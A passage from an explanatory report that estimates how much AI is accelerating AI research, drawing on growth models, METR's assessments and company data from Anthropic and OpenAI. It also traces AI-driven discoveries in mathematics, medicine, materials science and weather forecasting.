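The objection is a stronger argument for a limit on how much AI could accelerate research than for no acceleration at all. At an elasticity of 0.83, AI could make research 10 times as fast before that limit became severe, but at 0.5 it could barely double the speed.

### Why efficiency and capability both have to improve

The growth equation treats research effort as one quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds this implausible, because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same doubt applies to running many copies of a mediocre AI model.

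Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. Doing an automated task better counts as efficiency, which differs from ordinary usage. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of work on one group holds back the research as a whole.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers, and AI can do a share α of the tasks and supplies as much labour as X researchers. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and people work only on the tasks AI can't do, research output is 1/(α²/X + (1 − α)²/100).

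| | AI labour worth 1,000 researchers | AI labour worth 100,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do 50% of tasks | 364 | 400 |
| AI can do 99% of tasks | 1,100 | 92,584 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, 100 times as much AI labour raises output by just 10%, because the laboratory still has only 100 people for the other half. Raising the share AI can do to 99% without adding AI labour triples output. Output rises no further because the laboratory has the equivalent of only 1,100 researchers in total, and some of the people have moved to automated tasks. Making both changes raises output about 250-fold.

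A "software intelligence explosion" is an acceleration that sustains itself with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In the model, it requires two returns to be above 1:

r_E = λη/β and r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β).

A 1% rise in the technology level A raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If η is 1, the efficiency return r_E equals r in the simpler model. The smaller of the two returns, r_E and r_C, determines whether growth speeds up in the long run. AI labour becomes scarce relative to the difficulty of new ideas if r_E is too low, and human work becomes the bottleneck if r_C is too low.

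To estimate the capability returns, Tadepalli starts from METR's finding that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software. Tadepalli then uses the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. If 50% of the work requires people today, that share would fall to 20% after one doubling and 8% after two.

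These steps give an r_C of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The 60% figure depends on just 15 tasks that take people over four hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks over one hour lowers that figure to 30% and r_C to about 1.4. The method also assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its 50% horizon, but models fail many of those tasks.

The efficiency returns are lower, at 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli averaged four estimates of how fast efficiency improves, giving half the weight to the first one below and a sixth to each of the others. Dividing each by the growth of leading companies' staff shows how much they disagree:

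| What the estimate measures | Yearly rise in efficiency | r_E |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, after allowing for better chips | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Computing power for training language models | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Computing power for training image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Improvements in language models that help equally at every scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |

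The last estimate comes from researchers who retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, but a 2,700-fold gain came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. If that is typical, much of the past progress in software depended on growing computing power and would have been far slower with a fixed number of chips.

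Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that cover the published evidence. The returns on efficiency and capability were both above 1 in 49% of the draws. Only efficiency fell short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are partly a matter of choice. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, since efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

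Even if the central estimates are right, the acceleration would be mild. With λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes a year, an r of 1.07 gives ten doublings of efficiency in 8.2 years, compared with ten years at a constant rate. The condition is about the long run, so AI could speed up research for several years even if one of the returns is below 1.

The model leaves out two things that could change the result in opposite directions. It never reaches full automation, and it counts superhuman skill at choosing research directions only as an efficiency gain, so it may understate what very capable AI could do. It also omits the computing power that experiments need. In Ho and Whitfill's broader measure of research effort, that computing power makes up about two-thirds of the total and grows 3.7-fold a year. Using this measure lowers the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80, which is too low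 for progress to keep accelerating without more chips.

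## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

To apply the growth equation, we need to know how much AI already adds to research effort. Published figures range from a 19% slowdown to a 12-fold gain, partly because they measure different things. AI can make someone ten times as fast at one task without making their whole job ten times as productive, and a company with more productive researchers may still have to wait for chips.

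### Why self-reports mislead

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source software they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%, but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. At those rates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it but seem to take about 80, so the developers overestimated their speed with AI by roughly half.

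AI tools have since improved so much that the slowdown result is out of date. The error in self-assessment may also have shrunk, since some of it came from inexperience with AI, but nobody has shown that it is gone.

In a follow-up METR reported in February 2026, developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because 30–50% of the developers had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. For example, if AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds four of those five tasks, the measured saving is only 8%.

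Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. In a spring survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported that using AI made them about 3 times as fast but increased the value of what they produced by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Both can be true if people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing by hand. For example, if AI cuts the time to build a chart from three hours to one, the work is three times as fast. But if the chart was worth only an hour of effort, nobody would have made it by hand, and the gain in value is close to zero.

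Anthropic's surveys gave higher figures. In March 2026 its staff reported a median 4-fold gain in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* explains that, if taken literally, this would make AI as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, and considers that very unlikely. METR (2026) judged an earlier Anthropic survey to be weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing.

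By October, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model were reporting an average 12-fold gain in informal Slack polls. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR gave the figure very little weight because people had put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

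### What eight times as much code implies

Counting lines of code avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers each contributed 8 times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the increase implies for research output, though some METR colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

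The simplest version treats research output as a product of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussion:

output = code^β × other work^(1−β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code rises 8-fold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^β. Kwa uses 50% for β, which gives 2.83, but is unsure of the true value.

| Share of time spent coding before AI | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
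|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in a researcher's output | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work, but other values barely change the estimated rise in output. If the elasticity is 0.5, researchers shift most of the time they save on coding to other work, so AI has to make coding 23 times as fast for code to rise 8-fold, and output then rises 2.75-fold. If the elasticity is 2, researchers spend 83% of their time coding, so AI has to make coding only 4.8 times as fast for the same rise in code, and output rises 2.91-fold.

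The two effects nearly cancel because 8 happens to be close to e², or about 7.4. For a rise in code by a factor M, moving the elasticity σ slightly away from 1 changes the logarithm of the gain by about

β(1−β)(−ln M + (ln M)²/2)(σ − 1).

The middle bracket is zero when ln M = 2. The result would depend much more on the elasticity if code had risen 3-fold or 50-fold.

The quality of the code matters more. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa uses 1.83 as a rough central value, and dividing by it would reduce the 8-fold rise to 4.4-fold. AI may also speed up writing low-stakes code, such as a tool for displaying results, far more than writing the code for a large training run.

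| Assumption | Gain in a researcher's output |
|---|---|
| All code is equally valuable | 2.83 |
| AI helps less with high-stakes code | 2.33–2.66 |
| AI helps less with high-stakes code, and its code is 1.83 times as long | 1.84–2.08 |
| All code is equally valuable, and AI also makes other work 1.3 times as fast | 3.22 |

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. It could still be too high if researchers write code that contributes nothing to research, perhaps because they enjoy working with agents. Longer code probably can't explain most of the rise in output per person. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, and output more than tripled over the next two quarters.

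A company also needs chips to turn researchers' work into better models. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is roughly labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If computing power stays the same, a 2.83-fold gain in labour makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the speed takes a 3.52-fold gain in labour. The exponents are a judgment, and the result depends on the formula. If labour and computing power instead have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the 2.83-fold gain makes research only about 1.5 times as fast.

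### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Better evidence would measure the company's progress directly. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models, the amount of compute used for training, records of algorithmic efficiency and spending on agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

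The main public result is the 1.9-fold acceleration on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. In the year from October 2025, Anthropic made about as much progress as it had previously made in two years. Taking the other evidence into account as well, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

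METR's estimate depends on unreleased models, including three that Anthropic finished training between July and October, code-named Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic's own published estimate, in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. Even internal scores lag behind the research, because a gain in research speed shows up in capabilities only after the company has trained a model that benefits from it, as METR (2026) pointed out in July.

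METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it is very uncertain, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. The 80% is a share of the increase in speed, so if the rate of progress doubled, AI would have raised it to 1.8 times the earlier rate. The table compares this with a smaller share for AI.

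| Total acceleration | 1.3-fold | 2-fold | 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up from AI if it caused 80% of the increase | 1.24 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Speed-up from AI if it caused 40% of the increase | 1.12 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

In Greenblatt's formula, a 1.8-fold speed-up corresponds to a 2.9-fold gain in researchers' output, close to Kwa's estimate from lines of code. Both figures are too uncertain for the match to mean much, but they come from different data. A 12-fold gain would make research 3.9 times as fast, which is above METR's range even if AI caused all of the acceleration. Either the staff overestimated the 12-fold gain or most of it does not improve the company's models.

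METR lists reasons the 1.9-fold estimate could be too high or too low. AECI favours tasks with checkable answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's earlier growth of 13.6 points a year may also have been unusually slow. A 1.9-fold increase brings it to about 26 points a year, which would be only a 1.5-fold increase if the company's normal rate were 17. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further shortly before the assessment, and the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

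METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments that would stop capabilities from improving over the next 12 months. But it is not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data arrived.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, the redacted material includes estimates of how much training research had sped up, a breakdown of progress between compute, data and algorithms, and the analysis of several bottlenecks. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing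 the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

The assessment is still stronger evidence than the company's own statements. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic's August risk report described research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. METR, which also saw a private version of the report, said the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

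The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". To meet it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that it already has. That is reasonable but uncertain, because the central estimate is 1.9 and the interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, includes values on both sides of 2.

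### Whether more spending explains the acceleration

The main rival explanation is that Anthropic put more into research. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which suggests that Anthropic's faster-growing spending and other inputs could account for much of the speed-up. Imas and Garicano do not settle how large AI's share was. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions similar doubts from researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who questioned the public report's rigour and pointed out that spending on compute grew even faster than capabilities.

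To explain an acceleration, research inputs must have risen above their old trend, because inputs that grow at a constant rate give steady progress in the growth equation. Suppose a company that used to double its research inputs every year quadruples them in one year. It then has twice the inputs that the old trend would have given it. If λ, the exponent that allows for duplicated work, is 0.5, progress becomes √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, that is roughly half of a 1.9-fold acceleration.

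METR's finding about training compute rules out one version of this explanation, but not a surge in hiring, data purchases or chips for experiments. METR had data on staff numbers and many of the other inputs, though readers of the public version can't repeat its calculation.

Part of the disagreement is also about how to account for AI agents. Agents run on chips, so a company that uses more agents spends more on compute. An economist might count that money as a larger input, while METR would count the resulting progress as a contribution from AI. At OpenAI, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 days. Forecasters need to estimate how much progress the company would have made by spending the same money on people and experiments instead.

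### What agents do inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published more detailed data than Anthropic. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), released in September, showed that by mid-August OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked less than the humans. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although they also had more computing power. Agents spent little of their effort on high-level planning. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours needed at least one human intervention.

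In a November update, OpenAI estimated how often agents finished tasks without help. The rate for tasks of 2–4 hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. Results varied by type of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned to avoid tasks that agents fail, the success rate would rise even with the same model, while if they delegated harder tasks, the figures would understate the improvement.

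People still supplied most of the important ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that, for GPT-6 Astra, pretraining researchers credited humans with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

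OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the newest coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without, each person's output is 1.67 times as high. Under Greenblatt's formula, the headcount answer implies that research is 1.32 times as fast, and the compute answer implies 1.17 times. These answers are still opinions, and staff may have compared the newest agents with older ones instead of with no AI. But asking what staff would give up produced a far smaller estimated gain than asking staff at Anthropic about their productivity.

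OpenAI's models have not improved twice as fast either. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's internal version of Epoch AI's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against 14 a year since late 2024 in Epoch AI's own estimate. That is only 17% faster. But agent time per researcher surged late in this period, rising 11-fold between May and October 2026 to 5.7 eight-hour days for each calendar day, so most of its effect on models may not be visible yet.

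### Naam's objection

Naam argues that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. In data from inside the companies, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already corrects for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

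The table shows a rough check, made by fitting METR's logistic curve to two points from OpenAI's published percentages. The fit treats tasks in the 2–4 hour band as 2.8 hours long and those in the 4–8 hour band as 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
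| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is nearly as fast as the 131-day doubling time in METR's benchmark trend. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third. The 80% figures are uncertain because the calculation extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of minutes. Still, they fit Naam's finding that reliability in real work has improved slowly, and they suggest that agents became much better at long tasks without losing their tendency to fail at short ones.

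Some of the 33-fold gap comes from differences in how task times are measured. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to the task, and someone who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's times describe its own experts, a 16-minute task there could take up to 160 minutes on METR's scale, and the gap could shrink to about 3-fold. Nobody has measured the correct conversion for OpenAI's tasks.

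An agent can also save time without being reliable, as long as its mistakes are easy to spot. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, while instructing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand.

| Agent's success rate | 23% | 46% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's average time | 2.8 hours | 2.1 hours | 1.1 hours |
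| Speed-up | 1.07 | 1.4 | 2.7 |

Under these assumptions, the agent hardly helped in March but saved almost a third of the time in October. If checking and instructing take a full hour, the speed-up at 46% falls to 1.15. Checking can be slow because work that looks finished can contain errors that take people a long time to correct, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports.

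Naam's evidence is therefore strong against forecasts that extrapolate from a benchmark trend to predict that AI will soon do months of research alone. It is much weaker against METR's finding about Anthropic, where the staff said that most of the gain came from AI assisting people. An assistant that fails half the time can still double the pace of some work, although a person has to check what it produces.

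### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The most direct test would be for a company to randomly give some teams the newest model and others a model from a year earlier, which would avoid the refusals that spoiled METR's follow-up. The test should last for months and cover whole teams, because a trial of single tasks misses delays such as waiting for chips. It would also need to be large. METR's 246 tasks gave an interval of about 18 percentage points on each side of the estimate. Because the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, narrowing it to 5 points on each side would take over 3,000 similar tasks.

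Separating AI's contribution from that of larger inputs would require companies to publish quarterly figures for research staff, experiment and training compute, and spending on data and agents. They could hide the actual amounts by setting each series to 100 in 2024. If the inputs other than AI stayed on their old trends while progress doubled, Imas and Garicano's explanation would fail. If those inputs rose well above trend just before progress sped up, METR's 80% would look too high.

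Algorithmic efficiency would provide another check. If the compute needed to reach a fixed score used to fall 3-fold a year and now falls 9-fold, the rate of software progress has doubled on a log scale, regardless of the size of training runs. This quantity also contributed the most to the uncertainty in Tadepalli's model of whether progress can keep accelerating.

The data on agents would be more useful if companies kept a fixed set of past research tasks and ran every new model on it, so that changes in what people delegate didn't affect the results. They should date each score by when training finished and include unreleased models. The set also needs tasks that a program can't grade. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) distinguishes AI that improves narrowly, on benchmarks of AI research, from AI that improves at a broad range of valuable tasks, and scores on checkable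 problems alone can't be used to distinguish them.

Wu calculates from existing data that the feedback from AI to AI research is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it appears to be strengthening. Wu also lists measurements that companies could feasibly share. Companies could publish most of them as ratios, which would answer much of McCandlish's concern, because a rival who learned that a company's efficiency was improving twice as fast would not learn how the company achieved it.

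## Following AI discoveries from result to use

An AI company can start using a better training method within weeks, because the people who find it also run the training. A new drug needs years of tests first. A discovery can pass through five stages: an idea, a check by reasoning or computation, an experiment, approval by a regulator or customer, and use. Some fields skip stages. A theorem, for example, needs no experiment.

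The longest gap between the dates a discovery entered successive stages shows where it waited. For a whole field, the average wait at a stage is the number of results waiting there divided by the number that leave each year. In the invented battery laboratory described earlier, 38 electrolytes were waiting for a safety rig that could test one a year, so a new design would wait 38 years, however quickly the AI produced it.

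### How much one faster stage can help

Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up part of a process. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. If a share p of the total time becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to get from idea to pharmacy, and AI cuts the 4 years spent finding and designing the molecule to a tenth of that time. Those 4 years shrink to 0.4 and the other 8 stay the same, so the drug takes 8.4 years and the whole process is about 1.4 times as fast. If finding and designing the molecule took no time at all, the process would still take 8 years, making it 1.5 times as fast.

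| Share of the time that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The law applies to the time a single discovery takes when its stages follow one another. AI can also increase the number of discoveries that reach use, even if it doesn't shorten any stage. If a company starts 20 drug programmes a year and 1 in 20 succeeds, raising the success rate to 1 in 10 doubles its output from one drug a year to two, though each drug still takes 12 years.

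### The cost of rejecting wrong answers

In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematics, on 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Of the 200 answers people could clearly evaluate, 137 were wrong and only 6.5% were useful, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*. People therefore had to read about 15 answers to find a useful one.

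If an answer costs g to produce and c to check, and a share q of the answers are good, each good answer costs (g + c)/q on average. The table uses Aletheia's 6.5% for q and invented costs for g and c.

| | A program checks for $1 | An expert checks for $500 | A laboratory checks for $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer costs $10, and 6.5% are good | $169 | $7,850 | $769,000 |
| Each answer costs $1, and 6.5% are good | $31 | $7,710 | $769,000 |
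| Each answer costs $10, and 65% are good | $17 | $785 | $76,900 |

Cheaper answers cut the cost by four-fifths when a program checks them, but save almost nothing when a laboratory does. With laboratory checking, AI helps mainly by being right more often.

### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

AlphaProof Nexus, a later DeepMind system, checks proofs as it searches for them. A model writes proof steps in Lean, the compiler rejects faulty ones, and the model uses the error messages in its next attempt. People look only at the finished proofs. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that the system solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a few hundred dollars per problem. If every attempt cost $300, each solution cost about $12,000 including the failures, but the failures took hardly any of the mathematicians' time.

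The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture went from idea to accepted result very quickly. It concerns polynomials in n variables, each equal to 0 or 1, whose value always lies between 0 and 1. As Aaronson (2026) states it in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, the conjecture is that if such a polynomial has degree d and its value varies by a fixed amount across inputs, some variable has an influence of at least 1/poly(d). A variable's influence measures how much the polynomial's value tends to change when that variable flips.

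A quantum algorithm that reads its input only a few times corresponds to a polynomial of low degree. A classical algorithm can then find and read the polynomial's influential variables, one after another. So a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than a classical one needs.

Physical Superintelligence, a start-up, ran a research system on the problem using an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, according to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026). Two independent implementations of Lean accepted the four final theorems, although one theorem relied on an earlier result that nobody had translated into Lean.

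UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that the company kept the result private until the model was close to release, which gave it time to show the proof to specialists. Aaronson considered the proof correct without fully understanding it, and a group of leading researchers had understood it well enough to explain it. Researchers could use the result as soon as they trusted the proof, by no longer looking for speed-ups of this kind. This changes little in practice, because most of them had not expected such speed-ups to exist.

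The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture is about number systems in which factorisation into primes may not be unique. A whole number factors into primes in only one way, but among numbers of the form a + b√−5, the number 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). A system's class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the statistics of class groups for number systems built on the square root of a negative number. One prediction is that these groups have, on average, exactly 2 elements whose fifth power is the identity. If every class group had either 1 or 5 such elements, a quarter of the groups would have 5.

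Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn proved the matching statement for 3 in 1971. For 5, mathematicians could not even show that the average had an upper limit, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). On 2 December 2026 Google DeepMind released a 191-page proof of the prediction for 5. Its AI agents found the proof under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano and also put the main theorem into Lean. The Lean files were still to come the next day, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), so other mathematicians could read the argument but not yet rerun the check.

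Researchers usually check an AI discovery soon after it appears, but understanding it takes longer. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two groups confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has 17 million lines of Lean, a day after it appeared. For most of history, only someone who followed a proof's reasoning could check it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that Lean separates checking from understanding, so mathematicians can know that a theorem is true before anyone can explain why.

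That queue grew sharply on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 377 claimed proofs in 722 papers. It withdrew three of the papers within days because of a misplaced minus sign, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. About 42% of the papers had Lean versions, but some of those appeared to prove weaker statements than those in the papers. One of the results was the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. If specialists could work through ten of the 377 results a week, they would need about 38 weeks to finish.

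### Medicine

Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein called TNIK as a drug target and to design rentosertib, the molecule that targets it. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Like other drugs, it has to pass through three phases of trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 tests whether it works in a larger group.

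Rentosertib's Phase 2a trial had 71 patients. After 12 weeks, those who took 60 mg once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 ml more air than at the start, while patients on a placebo lost an average of 20.3 ml, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The result is promising, but the evidence is weak because the trial divided the patients into four groups of about 18 and lasted only 12 weeks, a short time in a disease that lasts for years.

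Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a Phase 3 trial designed to enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks. The first patient received a dose in September 2026. The lead investigator, quoted by Insilico Medicine (2026), expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3 if all goes well. The 52 weeks of treatment would take up a quarter to a third of that time, and most of the rest would go on recruiting patients at 47 hospitals, analysing the results and waiting for the regulator.

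Other drugs have failed at this point. In May 2025 Recursion, another company that uses AI to find drugs, stopped developing REC-994, a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain. Longer-term data had not confirmed the encouraging signs in its Phase 2 trial.

Jayatunga and colleagues counted the successes and failures of AI-discovered drugs up to the end of 2023 in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). The table compares their counts with the rates that BIO, an American industry association, calculated for all drugs.

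| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | 21 of 24 (88%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| 95% interval for the success rate | 68–97% | 12–74% |
| All drugs, 2011–2020 | 52% | 29% |

The Phase 1 rate is good evidence that these molecules are safe enough to continue, though companies may have chosen easier targets. Phase 2 is the first real test of whether a drug works, and 4 successes out of 10 is compatible with no improvement. If both central estimates are right and AI-discovered drugs do as well as others from Phase 3 onwards, about 18% of those that enter trials would reach patients, compared with 8% of all drugs that do. The same number of programmes would then produce more than twice as many new drugs, a larger gain than instant design would bring. But nobody can yet calculate a Phase 3 success rate for drugs designed by generative AI, because Insilico describes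 its Phase 3 trial as the first for such a drug.

### Materials

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and rated 381,000 of them stable. A crystal is "stable" here if calculations predict that it would not break down into other compounds, but it may still be impossible to make or have no use. On the same day, researchers in Berkeley, California, announced that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 new target compounds in 17 days.

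Chemists who examined both claims found less than had been reported. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed GNoME's predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-analysed the A-Lab's X-ray measurements and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. In about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the robot had probably made a known compound in which different elements randomly share the same positions in the crystal. The predictions had given each element its own positions, and the automated analysis missed the difference.

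In January 2025 Microsoft reported that its MatterGen model had designed a crystal with a target resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals, and that a laboratory had made the crystal and measured 169. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that the compound matched one described in 1972 and included in MatterGen's training data. The model had still found a material with roughly the requested property, which is useful, but the material was not new.

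In materials science, AI can easily predict new compounds and robots can make them quickly, but experts still have to work out what a robot has made. Finding a use for it takes even longer, and the number of predicted crystals doesn't measure progress on either step.

One study appeared to measure the whole path. In November 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which described 1,018 scientists at an unnamed American company. According to the paper, an AI tool raised the number of materials they discovered by 44%, patent applications by 39% and product prototypes by 17%. The figures looked plausible because bottlenecks would shrink the gain from stage to stage, and prominent economists praised the work.

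In May 2025 MIT disowned the paper, saying it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It withheld the details, citing student privacy. The paper should no longer count as evidence for either side of the argument. Outsiders had been unable to check it because they didn't know which company or materials it described. Readers of similar claims can usefully ask whether anyone else has seen the data and whether the discoverers can name a product that contains the material.

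### Weather

Weather forecasts are easy to check because the weather arrives within days. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are now about as accurate, on average, as earlier models' two-day forecasts. That gives people roughly an extra day to prepare.

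In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (2026) compared the model with the center's official forecasts up to 6 September 2026. The model predicted storm paths better than the official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted storm strength about as well. Part of one season is a small sample, but each new storm adds to it, whereas rentosertib's developers must wait years for one Phase 3 result.

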